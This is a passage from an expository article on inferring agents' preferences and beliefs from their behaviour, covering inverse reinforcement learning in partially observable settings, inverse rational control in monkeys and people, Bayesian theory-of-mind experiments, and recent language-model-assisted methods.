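where a₁:T and o₁:T are the lists of actions and observations. To work out the factor for time t, the observer starts from the candidate b₀ and updates it on everything the agent had seen by then, which gives b_t. Solving the planning problem for U gives the expected utility of each action at that belief, and the softmax rule turns these utilities into probabilities. The factor is the probability of the action that the agent took. The observer can simply multiply the factors because the belief contains everything in the past that bears on the next choice.

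The formula leaves out the probability that the light was on because it depends on the market, not on the agent's tastes or starting belief, so it is the same for every candidate and cancels. Many of the methods below also leave out the prior and look for the single candidate that makes the product largest, called the maximum likelihood estimate.

### One trip to the café

Suppose the agent can't look and must choose between the café and the market, with α = 1. As before, the café is worth 4 to the agent and a closed market is worth 2. The observer doesn't know whether an open market is worth 5 or 10 to the agent and considers the two values equally likely. The agent goes to the café.

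One observer assumes the agent knows the market is open. If the market is worth 10, it beats the café by 6, and the agent would choose the café with probability 1/(1 + e⁶), or 0.0025. If it is worth 5, that probability is 1/(1 + e), or 0.269. The posterior probability that the market is worth 10 is therefore 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.269), or about 1%.

Another observer thinks the agent's belief that the market is open is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. This observer compares four explanations, each with a prior of 25%.

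| Worth of an open market | Agent's belief that it is open | Expected utility of the market | Chance of choosing the café | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.769 | 39.4% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 0.005 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.846 | 43.3% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.332 | 17.0% |

Each posterior is the chance of choosing the café in its row divided by the sum of all four chances, 1.951. The top two rows together give a probability of about 40% that the market is worth 10. If the observer learns that the agent's belief was 0.1, only two rows remain, and that probability becomes 0.769/(0.769 + 0.846), or about 48%.

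The observer who is 99% sure that the market is worth only 5 gets nearly all of that confidence from an assumption about what the agent knew. The observer at 48% has learned almost nothing about the agent's tastes, because an agent that expects the market to be closed will usually go to the café however much it likes the market. Knowing an agent's belief can also make a choice more revealing. If the observer had learned that the belief was 0.9, the probability that the market is worth 10 would have fallen to 2%.

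The observer who is unsure of the belief learns more about it than about the agent's tastes. The probability that the belief was 0.1 rises from 50% to 83%. The two unknowns are also now linked. If the market is worth 10, the belief was almost certainly 0.1, but if it is worth 5, there is still a 28% chance that the belief was 0.9. An observer who recorded only a 40% chance that the market is worth 10 and an 83% chance that the belief was 0.1 would lose this link, and would not know how to revise one probability after learning more about the other unknown.

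Random choice can explain the trip to the café as well as ignorance can. Suppose an observer is certain that the agent knew the market was open, but assigns a 50% probability to the agent choosing at random (α = 0). A random agent goes to the café half the time whatever the market is worth, and the observer again ends up with a 40% probability that the market is worth 10.

Watching the agent repeat the same choice helps only slowly. If the agent starts every day with the same belief and goes to the café ten days in a row, the observer becomes nearly certain that the belief is 0.1, but the probability that the market is worth 10 only falls from 40% to 28%. A choice made from a less extreme belief is more useful. If the observer knows that the agent started with a belief of 0.2, saw the light on and went to the market, that trip raises the probability that the market is worth 10 from 50% to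 71%.

### What the observer can see

So far, the observer has either known what the agent saw or watched an agent that saw nothing. Now suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.2, glances at the light and goes to the café. An observer standing beside it knows whether the light was on. An observer who later reads the market's records knows whether the market was open, but has to guess what the agent saw. An observer who only sees the agent in the café knows neither.

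| What the observer knows | Chance of the café if the market is worth 10 | Chance if it is worth 5 | Posterior for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light was on | 0.19 | 0.67 | 22% |
| The light was off | 0.85 | 0.87 | 49% |
| The market was open | 0.26 | 0.69 | 27% |
| The market was closed | 0.65 | 0.81 | 45% |
| Neither | 0.57 | 0.79 | 42% |

The observer who knows that the market was open averages over what the agent might have seen. The light is on 90% of the time when the market is open, so the chance of the café for a market worth 10 is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.85, or 0.26. For a series of choices, the general formula is

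$$P(a_{1:T}\mid s_{1:T},U,b_0,\alpha)\;\propto\;\sum_{o_{1:T}}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T} O(s_t,a_{t-1},o_t)\,C_{U,\alpha}(a_t;b_t)$$

where each b_t depends on the observations up to that time. The sum covers every series of observations that the agent could have had. Their number grows exponentially with the length of the record, so in practice the observer has to sample them or approximate.

If the observer doesn't know the state either, they must also average over the possible states, using their own probabilities rather than the agent's. The 42% in the table is for an observer who, like the agent at the start, gives the market a 20% chance of being open. An observer who started at 80% would expect the agent to have seen the light on, and would arrive at 32%. The agent's choice is also evidence about the world. After seeing the agent go to the café, the observer who started at 20% should lower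 the probability that the market is open to 14%.

Laboratory experimenters usually know the state but not what their subject perceived. In *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, a computer draws the target and the pointer, so the researchers know exactly where both are, but each subject sees them imprecisely. The researchers infer how uncertain the subject is about the two positions, how much the subject minds the effort of moving, and how the subject's model of the task differs from the real task. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also describes the reverse situation, in which the agent knows its state perfectly and the observer sees the agent's states and actions imperfectly.

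### Enumerating and sampling explanations

The café and market problem is small enough for the observer to try every explanation on a grid. This program reproduces the table of four explanations.

```python
from itertools import product
from math import exp

def cafe(worth, belief, alpha):
    market = belief * worth + (1 - belief) * 2
    return 1 / (1 + exp(alpha * (market - 4)))

grid = product([5, 10], [0.1, 0.9], [1])   # worth, belief, alpha
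weight = {h: cafe(*h) for h in grid}
total = sum(weight.values())
posterior = {h: w / total for h, w in weight.items()}
```

Adding values to the lists makes the grid finer, and if the last list has a second value, the observer has to infer the noise level as well. But the curse of dimensionality applies here too. Ten unknown quantities with ten possible values each give ten billion explanations, and in a sequential problem the observer has to solve a planning problem for each one.

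Sampling avoids visiting the whole grid. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning takes a random walk through the possible utility functions. At each step, the program proposes a small change to the current function and compares the two posteriors. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior. If a change lowers the posterior, the program accepts it with probability equal to the new posterior divided by the old one. The program therefore visits each function in proportion to its posterior. The total in Bayes' rule cancels out of the ratio, so the program never has to calculate it.

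In the lunch example, when a walk over both tastes and beliefs is at "worth 5, belief 0.1", it would accept a proposed move to "worth 10, belief 0.1" 91% of the time and one to "worth 10, belief 0.9" less than 1% of the time. The states the walk visits approximate the posterior, including the link between tastes and beliefs.

Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the agent sees the state, so their walk covers only utilities. Rawat and Rust point out that this method combines the softmax rule with hard values, which are calculated as if the agent will make no mistakes later. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that an earlier method by Ng and Russell, which picks the utility function that most clearly favours the observed behaviour, gives the most probable function under a particular prior. That prior favours functions that are zero nearly everywhere. An observer who picks one function by a rule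 of thumb may therefore be assuming a prior without having chosen it.

Economists reached a similar method through work on dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust credit Imai, Jain and Ching and, separately, Norets with bringing this kind of sampling to the field, both in 2009. Their programs can sample hidden quantities along with the parameters, so economists can drop the assumption that unseen tastes are independent from one moment to the next. The programs also improve their estimates of future values a little at each sampling step, instead of solving the whole planning problem for every proposal.

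### Planning inside the search

Other methods search for the single best explanation instead of sampling many good ones. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, from the 1980s, has two loops. The outer loop adjusts the utilities to make the observed choices more probable. For each adjustment, the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation to find out what an agent with those utilities would do. The inner loop takes most of the computation. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in each step of its usual method grows with the cube of the number of states, so with ten times as many states, each step takes about a thousand times as long.

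In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop. Under the softmax rule with α at 1, the log of the ratio of two actions' choice probabilities equals the difference in their expected utilities. If the agent goes to the market on 73 days out of 100 and to the café on 27, the log of 73/27 is about 1. The market's expected utility is therefore about 1 more than the café's, which makes it about 5. The observer can find this without solving any planning problem.

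When choices come in sequences, an action's expected utility also depends on what the agent will do later. Hotz and Miller's observer estimates these later choices from the data too, by assuming that in each state the agent will keep choosing each action as often as it has before. The observer then doesn't have to compute the best later choices, and the Bellman equation becomes a set of linear equations. If the utility function is a weighted sum of K known features, such as price and distance, the observer solves K + 1 of these sets once and can then try any weights with little computation.

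The shortcut is less precise, because errors in the estimated choice probabilities carry over into the utilities. Aguirregabiria and Mira showed in 2002 that the observer can correct this by repeatedly using the estimated utilities to compute better choice probabilities and then estimating the utilities again. If the estimates converge, this method gives the same answer as maximizing the same likelihood with nested loops, usually with less computation.

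Hotz and Miller's method requires the observer to know the situation in which the agent made each choice. That works when the agent and the observer both see the state, but an observer who can't see the agent's beliefs can't count how often the agent chooses the market at a belief of 0.4. The expected utility of 5 in the example fits an agent that is certain the market is open and values it at 5 just as well as one that values an open market at 10 and gives it a 37.5% chance of being open. Economists usually choose between such explanations by assuming rational expectations, which lets them estimate the agent's beliefs from how often things really happen.

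### Inverse reinforcement learning with hidden states

In 2011, Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim extended inverse reinforcement learning to agents in POMDPs. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), they adapted the methods of Ng and Russell and of Abbeel and Ng to two situations. The observer has the agent's complete policy in the easier one and only records of the agent's behaviour in the other. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that these records include the agent's observations as well as its actions, and that the observer also knows the agent's starting belief and can therefore reconstruct every later belief.

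Choi and Kim represented a policy as a finite-state machine, a diagram in which each node is an action and each arrow is an observation that leads to the next node. The lunch plan has three nodes. One arrow leads from "look" to "market" if the light is on, and another leads from "look" to "café" if it is off. The program searches for a utility function that explains the behaviour, improving its policy as it goes.

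If an exact agent follows the lunch plan from a starting belief of 0.2, the observer can bound how much the agent values an open market. The agent goes to the market at a belief of 0.43, so an open market must be worth at least 6.67. It stays away at a belief of 0.03, so an open market can be worth at most 60. Every value in between fits the plan perfectly, even though the observer knows the agent's whole policy and exact beliefs.

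Choi and Kim's methods, like Ng and Russell's, therefore need another rule for choosing one function. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, argues that a single estimate isn't useful in such cases and that the observer should report the whole set of functions that fit the choices. His approach comes from economics and first tests whether any utility function could have produced the choices. If one could, the observer can use the set to predict the agent's next action and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. His main example is a radar that adjusts its signal to a target, and he extends the method to agents that also choose how carefully to observe.

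Choi and Kim tested their methods only on fairly simple problems, because each step of the search required solving a POMDP. They also assumed that the agent knew how the state changes and what the signals mean, so it could be unsure only about the state itself.

### Inverse rational control

An animal searching for food may well be wrong about how its environment works. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) drops the assumption that the agent is right about this. Apart from softmax noise, the agent chooses optimally for the task as it believes it to be. The observer has to infer both what the agent wants and how it thinks the world works. Earlier methods usually assumed one of these was known in order to infer the other.

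Their test is a foraging task. Food appears in two boxes and disappears from them at random, and a colour on each box gives an unreliable clue to whether there is food inside. The agent can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle. It gains 1 for food and 0.2 for resting, and loses 0.3 for each press and 0.2 for each step. After opening a box, it knows the box is empty, and its belief that there is food inside then rises from zero.

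The observer sees everything the agent sees but can't calculate the agent's beliefs exactly, because Wu and colleagues round each belief to one of a limited number of levels and let it drift at random between neighbouring ones. They therefore use expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data with a hidden part. The observer starts with a guess at the agent's parameters and works out how probable each possible series of beliefs is, given the actions. The observer then adjusts the parameters to make the actions more probable on average over those beliefs. Repeating these two steps raises the likelihood until it reaches a peak, though there may be a higher one elsewhere.

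The second step uses the slope of the likelihood, which shows how to change each parameter to improve the fit. For an exact agent, this slope is unusable because a tiny change in utilities either has no effect on the agent's choice or switches it to a different action. With the softmax rule, the probability of each action changes gradually. Wu and colleagues set α at 5 in the units used here and show how to calculate the slope exactly from a set of linear equations.

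A short companion paper, *Inverse POMDP* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018), reports numerical results for a simpler version with no colours and a smaller reward for resting. The observer watched a simulated agent for 5,000 steps.

| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that food appears, box 1 | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| Chance per step that food appears, box 2 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
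| Chance per step that food disappears, box 1 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Chance per step that food disappears, box 2 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Utility of resting | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| Utility of a step of walking | −0.20 | −0.208 |
| Utility of pressing the button | −0.30 | −0.442 |

The estimate for walking is close, but the one for pressing the button is nearly 50% too large. The errors in the table partly offset one another, because an agent with the estimated parameters expects food sooner but minds pressing the button more. Five steps after emptying box 1, it would think there is a 47% chance of food there, while the real agent thinks there is a 40% chance. When Wu and colleagues simulated the estimated agent, it chose each action about as often as the real agent, spent about as long in each place and waited about as long between presses. A close match in behaviour therefore did not guarantee accurate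 utilities. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data.

In the longer paper, the simulated agent wrongly believed that food appeared in box 1 with probability 0.20 per step and disappeared with probability 0.10. The true probabilities were 0.15 and 0.05. Wu and colleagues again recovered parameters near the agent's own, and their estimates of its changing beliefs correlated strongly with its actual beliefs.

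### Continuous movement and private perceptions

Rounding beliefs to a few levels works for two boxes but not for an agent that steers through open space. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) uses an existing virtual-reality task from neuroscience. A "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground, and the subject has to steer to the spot and stop. There are no landmarks, so the subject can judge its position only from how the ground seems to flow past. The observer knows where the subject is and how it steers, but not how fast it thinks it is moving.

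Before searching for an explanation of the observed actions, Daptardar and colleagues trained one pair of neural networks to act well for a range of possible agents. The networks took each agent's parameters and belief as input, so trying a new explanation meant changing the parameters instead of solving a new planning problem.

They filled in the most probable perception at each moment instead of averaging over what the agent might have perceived. In the lunch example, this would mean assuming the light was on whenever the market was open and off whenever it was closed. The observer's figures for a market worth 10 would then be 22% and 49% instead of 27% and 45%. A later paper with the same title (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the full average by sampling 50 possible series of perceptions and weighting the evidence across them.

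Both methods worked on simulated agents. In Daptardar and colleagues' one-dimensional test, nearly all the true values lay within the estimated 95% confidence intervals. Kwon and colleagues recovered parameters close to the true ones from 500 attempts to catch a firefly, each with about 5 to 15 recorded moments. Experimenters can collect that much data because subjects repeat the task hundreds of times.

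The simulated agents, however, planned and updated their beliefs just as the observer assumed. Recovering their parameters shows that the inversion works when the model is correct, but not that the model describes animals accurately. Daptardar and colleagues likewise note that a good fit to real data would not prove that an animal's policy belongs to their family of models.

### Monkeys and people

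An animal's true utilities are unknown, so estimates of them can't be checked directly. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* addresses this by testing its method on people first. Humans and monkeys performed the same balancing task, which they could do by pursuing either of two objectives. The researchers told some of the humans which objective to pursue and checked that the method could identify it from their movements alone. They then applied the method to the monkeys. This is a stronger test than a simulation because the behaviour came from real subjects, though the method only had to distinguish between two objectives.

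In *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022), a conference abstract, inverse rational control captured monkeys' steering in the firefly task. The fitted model suggested that when the joystick behaves unexpectedly, a monkey changes how much it relies on what it sees, and that it values targets straight ahead more than those to the side. Targets to the side are also harder to reach, so the second result depends on how well the model separates value from effort and uncertainty.

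Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, fitted the model to 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical people. The autistic participants took more curved paths to the same targets and accelerated faster at the start. The groups differed little on any single parameter relative to the uncertainty of the estimates, but the parameters together separated them better. The largest contribution came from how strongly participants thought the joystick turned them. Other contributors included how heavily they penalized turning.

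One would expect that pattern if the data determine combinations of belief and cost more precisely than either alone. But Chen and colleagues chose the combination that best separated these 39 people, so it may separate new participants less well.

A further difficulty is that a foraging monkey may change its strategy during a session. *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update* (Alefantis, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a monkey that moved among three food boxes with noisy colour clues. The researchers calculated the monkey's beliefs with a simulator of the task, so they didn't have to derive the update by hand. They found that two to five numbers were enough to summarise a belief that formally covered a great many states. The belief about each box behaved much like a timer that restarted when the monkey opened the box and ran at a speed that depended on the box's quality.

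They then looked for several policies that the monkey might be switching between. The program correctly found the switches in a simulated record that alternated between monkey-like and random behaviour. It divided the real monkey's behaviour into three policies, but they had allowed it three and had not yet compared other numbers. They also assumed that the monkey had already learned how the boxes worked, so unlike Wu and colleagues, they couldn't have discovered that it was mistaken.

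Behavior outside the laboratory involves more unknowns. *Computational elements of natural vision* gives the example of people choosing where to look as they walk over rough ground. To model them, a researcher would need to know how uncertain they are about the terrain, how much each glance reduces that uncertainty, how precisely they think they can place their feet, and what they care about. The review therefore recommends starting with laboratory tasks that resemble natural ones but let the experimenter control these quantities.

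### Larger problems

*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) replaces the POMDP planning problem with a series of linear problems that are much easier to solve. This produces a policy that no small change would improve, though it may not be the best possible. With some extra information about the task, the method handled problems with tens of thousands of states and needed few demonstrations. The method is meant to learn a task from an expert, so Djeumou and colleagues judge it by whether the resulting policy completes the task and resembles the expert's behaviour. This is a weaker requirement than recovering the expert's utilities, as the example of the foraging agent's button shows.

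The largest applications assume that the agent sees the state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project in which Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. The estimated function improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has reduced the computation further. Oğuz and Bray (2026) rewrote the Bellman equation so that the search has no inner loop. They report that this speeds up estimation by up to a thousand times and allows the utility function to be a neural network. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) combined Hotz and Miller's shortcut with temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates future values from recorded steps, so the observer doesn't need a model of how the state changes. GLADIUS,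 a 2025 method, doesn't need such a model either. It trains one neural network to estimate the value of each action and another to estimate the value the agent expects to follow. It doesn't need separate estimates of the choice probabilities, and it provably converges on the right answer if the networks can represent it.

Researchers can use these methods to study choices that depend on very complicated states. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) used the text of chapters to estimate what readers of serialised fiction want. A reader's probabilities for the next chapter are hard to write down, so they used the chapters that actually followed instead.

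Using actual outcomes in place of the agent's expectations amounts to assuming rational expectations, as Rawat and Rust stress. If records showed the market open on nine days in ten, such a method would in effect set the agent's belief that the market is open at 0.9. After observing the agent go to the café once, it would put the probability that the market is worth 10 to the agent at 2%, even if the agent had stayed away because it thought the market was nearly always closed.

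## How people read beliefs and desires from behaviour

People who watch one another allow for more ignorance than the assumption of rational expectations does. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed viewers simple animations of a student looking for lunch. Viewers judged what he wanted and what he had believed when he set out. The researchers compared these judgements with the posterior of an observer who inverts a POMDP, an account they call Bayesian theory of mind. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to explain what people do by what they believe and want.)

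### The food trucks

In one animation, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit a campus with only two parking spots. As a student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. The Mexican truck never appears in the animation, so viewers can't have been assuming that people want whatever they walk towards.

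The student turned back, so he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. He must therefore have gone round the building hoping to find the Mexican truck, the only other option. How much he must have wanted it depends on how likely he thought it was to be there, as with the woman and the noodle shop. If the detour lowers his utility by 10 units wherever he ends up eating, he has to prefer the Mexican truck to the Korean one by more than 20 units at even odds, and by more than 100 at a one-in-ten chance.

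The walk fits either explanation, so the observer has to rely partly on priors to choose between them. In an earlier version of the model, each step cost 1 and each truck could have one of seven values, evenly spaced from −20 to 100. Of the 49 possible pairs of values for the Mexican and Korean trucks, 15 put the Mexican truck ahead by more than 20 and only one by more than 100. An observer with these priors will tend to conclude that the student was fairly hopeful.

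For a single action, the 2017 model has this posterior:

$$\Pr(B_0,B_1,D,P,S\mid A)\;\propto\;\Pr(A\mid B_1,D)\,\Pr(B_1\mid P,B_0)\,\Pr(P\mid S)\,\Pr(B_0,D,S)$$

S is the situation, which is where the student and the trucks are. P is the student's percept, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after it, D is his desires and A is his action. Read from the end, the right-hand side starts with the observer's prior over beliefs, desires and situations. The student then sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his belief by Bayes' rule, and chooses an action by the softmax rule, with a small cost for each step. This is the previous section's inversion formula with the agent's percept treated as a separate unknown.

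Because the posterior also covers the situation, an observer can learn about the world from the student's behaviour. If the student goes behind the building and doesn't come back, an observer who can't see the far spot can infer that a truck is parked there and that the student prefers it to the Korean one.

### Desires and beliefs

In the first experiment, 16 people from an MIT volunteer pool watched scenarios with different buildings, trucks, starting points and paths. They rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Over the 73 scenarios that Baker and colleagues analysed, the model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the average desire ratings and 0.78 with the average belief ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions and ratings always rose and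 fell in proportion. To avoid favouring models with more adjustable numbers, the researchers fitted each model to some of the scenarios, tested it on the others, and reported the median correlation over 100,000 random splits.

The 73 scenarios behind the figure for desires fall into only seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. Viewers' ratings of desires hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers accounted for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had a correlation of only 0.07 with the ratings, which is indistinguishable from zero. The experiment therefore shows that the model predicts how viewers' judgments of desires differ between the seven types, but not that it predicts finer differences within a type.

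Beliefs show the opposite pattern. The model fits viewers' ratings of beliefs less well overall, but those ratings did change with small differences in the layout, and the model predicted some of the changes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, suggest that beliefs are harder to read because actions point to them less directly than to desires. When a woman reaches for a glass, her movement points to what she wants, but less directly to what she thinks is in the glass.

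The 2011 paper reports correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. It almost certainly analyses the same data as the later paper, so it does not independently support the later result. Both papers describe 78 scenarios and 17 volunteers, six women and eleven men, and both exclude one man who misunderstood the instructions. The 2011 analysis used only the 54 scenarios in which the student reached a truck, because many participants had found the interrupted walks confusing.

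The 2017 analysis restored the interrupted walks but dropped five scenarios in which the student took the long way round a building. No belief or desire in the model could justify that route, and these scenarios had produced most of the model's largest errors in 2011. Viewers rated the student's beliefs and desires in these scenarios too, so they have some way of interpreting inefficient behaviour that the model lacks.

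### Working out what someone saw

In the second experiment, viewers instead knew the agent's preferences and had to infer what was in the world from his movements. An Afghan, a Burmese and a Colombian food cart stood in three places that only the agent could see. He liked Afghan food best and Colombian least, and either of his two favourite carts might be closed.

In one scenario, he sees the cart to the north, walks until he can see the western one, and then returns north to eat. The northern cart can't be Afghan, because he would have stayed there if it had been open and wouldn't have come back if it had been closed. If it were Colombian, he would have checked the east before settling for it, so it must be Burmese. The Afghan cart must be in the west and closed, because otherwise he would have gone on to look for it in the east. Viewers overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and the model's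 inference matched theirs.

The researchers analysed answers from 176 people in the United States, recruited online, who each rated six possible arrangements of the carts in 19 scenarios. The model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.91. The researchers chose a new noise level for this task but did not fit a new theory to it.

### What the rival models get wrong

The table compares the full model with three rivals.

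| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief: the agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost: walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic: weights on features of the movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief is the MDP agent from the first section, so it is bound to fail on beliefs. Its lower score on desires is more informative. Viewers' judgements of what the student liked depended on what they thought he believed, so a model that cannot attribute false beliefs to him gets both wrong.

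NoCost fails because, in it, walking takes no effort. Anyone might then look behind the building before lunch, whatever they expect to find, so the detour is uninformative. Viewers evidently treat the effort as a sign that the student had a reason to go.

In 2011, Baker and colleagues also tested a model of an agent that never updates its beliefs. To explain why the student turns back, that model has to give him implausible beliefs from the start. Its correlations were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs.

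MotionHeuristic predicts each rating from how far the student moves towards one option or another, without representing a mind. The researchers fitted its weights to the viewers' ratings, using 10 weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second. It predicts the belief ratings about as well as the full model does, so the full model's correlation with those ratings doesn't by itself show that viewers reason about the student's mind.

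The heuristic's other results count against it. Its predictions of beliefs fall mostly into two clusters, which separate high ratings from low ones but capture little of the variation within each group. It is the worst of the four models at predicting desires. In the second experiment, it has eight weights for each arrangement of the carts and only 19 scenarios to estimate them from, and its 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.83. However, a linear rule with a few hand-picked features is a weak baseline. A larger network trained on many more ratings might do better without any planning.

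### From viewers' judgements to real preferences

The student in the animation was a triangle moving along a path that the experimenters had chosen, so it had no preferences to recover. The correlations measure how closely the model agrees with viewers, and they would be just as high if viewers were systematically wrong about real students. Baker and colleagues also chose the noise level that best fitted the viewers' ratings, so it describes how erratic viewers expect people to be, which may differ from how erratic people are.

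A model that matches human judgement will recover true preferences only if human judgement is accurate. Baker and colleagues suggest it may be accurate here because walking to food without wasting effort is an ancient problem. People may solve it well, and may also have well-tuned expectations of how others solve it. But people could carry the same expectations into situations where others plan badly. The researchers suggest that experiments in which people violate expected utility are so striking because we overestimate how rational everyone is, including ourselves. In situations where people plan badly, a program that reproduced human judgement perfectly would overestimate their rationality too.

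Testing the accuracy of viewers' judgments would require real walkers whose tastes the experimenters had measured separately, for instance by offering them all three trucks in plain view. The food-truck study did not do this. It also compared the model with average ratings from adults, so it does not show whether individual viewers reason as the model does or at what age children begin to.

People's statements about beliefs are also difficult to treat as a standard because people may favour statements that explain behaviour over ones that are more likely to be true. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025), 41 people watched a player search boxes for keys, then ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one. When the player walks to box 1, "she believes box 2 is empty" may be more certainly true, but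 "she thinks there is a blue key in box 1" better explains the walk.

The rankings correlated at 0.81 with a measure of how far each belief caused the player's actions, but at only 0.36 with the probability that the player held the belief. This contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had chosen only plausible statements, so differences in probability could explain less of the rankings. But people who describe someone's beliefs in their own words evidently look for a good explanation as well as reporting what is likely. The food-truck viewers had less opportunity to do this because they rated every possibility on a fixed list.

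A simulation can provide the missing truth. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians who walk among 24 places with known preferences, some of them wrongly believing that three to five places are closed. They trained a neural network to infer the preferences and beliefs from the pedestrians' paths. The network was right 76% of the time about whether a pedestrian believed a place was open, but pedestrians believed most places were open, so that figure flatters it. On the places they believed closed, its F1 score was 33%. (F1 combines the share of false beliefs that the network found with the share of its reports that were correct.)

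When Doering and colleagues removed the part of the network that represents beliefs, the network's accuracy in predicting destinations changed by less than one percentage point. Good predictions of where people will go are therefore weak evidence that a program can infer what they believe. The network was also trained on the true beliefs and preferences, which records of real people don't contain.

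### Giving part of the work to a language model

Listing every possible belief and desire and planning for each combination is manageable for three trucks, but not for everything a person might look for in a furnished flat. Since 2024, several groups have done parts of this work with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark used to compare most of these systems. It has 134 videos of simulated people searching a home, with text that supplies details the camera misses, and 600 questions with two possible answers each. Half are about what the person believes, given what they want, and half are about what they want. For example, if Jennifer has been looking for a cupcake and is about to open a cabinet, she probably thinks there is a cupcake inside, whether or not there is.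 In a question about what she wants, if she opens the cabinet and closes it without taking anything, she is probably looking for something that wasn't in it.

Their system, BIP-ALM, replaces the planner with a small language model. It first turns the video and text into a list of objects, places and actions, and uses what was visible to work out where the person could still believe the object to be. The language model then estimates how likely each observed action would be for someone with a given goal and belief, which avoids solving a POMDP. The system compares two explanations by multiplying the ratios of these probabilities. If each of three actions is three times as likely under the first explanation, and the two were equally plausible beforehand, the first comes out 27 times as likely. A small error that the language model repeats at every step is multiplied in the same way.

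BIP-ALM answered 76.7% of the questions correctly, while people got 93.0% right. GPT-4V, then a leading model for images and text, got 44.0% right when the researchers simply gave it the question, below the 50% expected from guessing. It was right on 13% of the questions about short-term false beliefs, apparently because it confused what the person believed with what was true. It was right on 4% of the questions in which someone closes a container without taking anything. Jin and colleagues think it assumed the person must want something inside.

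They also had three people steer a figure through new apartments towards goals the researchers had assigned. They report that BIP-ALM worked on these recordings too. This comes closer than the food-truck experiment to testing whether someone's goals can be recovered, since the goals were known and the behaviour was human.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, keep this design but score the actions with a much larger language model. They train only a small model on the task and compare it with an untrained copy. If training has doubled the small model's probability for walking to a cabinet, they double the large model's score for that action too, then rescale the scores so they add up to one.

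With a 405-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on MMToM-QA from 69.4% to 81.3%. Most of the gain was on questions about goals, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 77.1%. On questions about beliefs, it rose from 82.0% to 87.1%. With text alone, the system scored 77.8%, compared with 61.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.6% for o3-mini, two models designed to reason at length before answering.

### Letting the language model choose the hypotheses

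The language model can also supply the hypotheses to be compared. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) adapted the food-truck task to three restaurants in a series of rooms. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes and estimated how likely each action would be under each one. An ordinary program then applied Bayes' rule.

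In one test, the agent passes a Chinese restaurant, reaches a room from which it can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and returns to eat Chinese food. The system gave a 48.4% probability to the hypothesis that the agent prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o, when prompted directly, gave it 1.2%, less than the 5% it would have if all 20 hypotheses were equally likely. Two more elaborate ways of prompting GPT-4o made it increasingly confident that the agent liked Chinese food best, because the agent ended up at the Chinese restaurant.

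Having a program do the arithmetic helps weaker language models most. Gelpí and colleagues tested seven models on ten paths and compared the results with an exact Bayesian calculation. When a program did the arithmetic, the results from all seven correlated significantly with the exact answers, and GPT-4o's correlation was 0.94. Only three models' results correlated significantly when the models did the arithmetic themselves.

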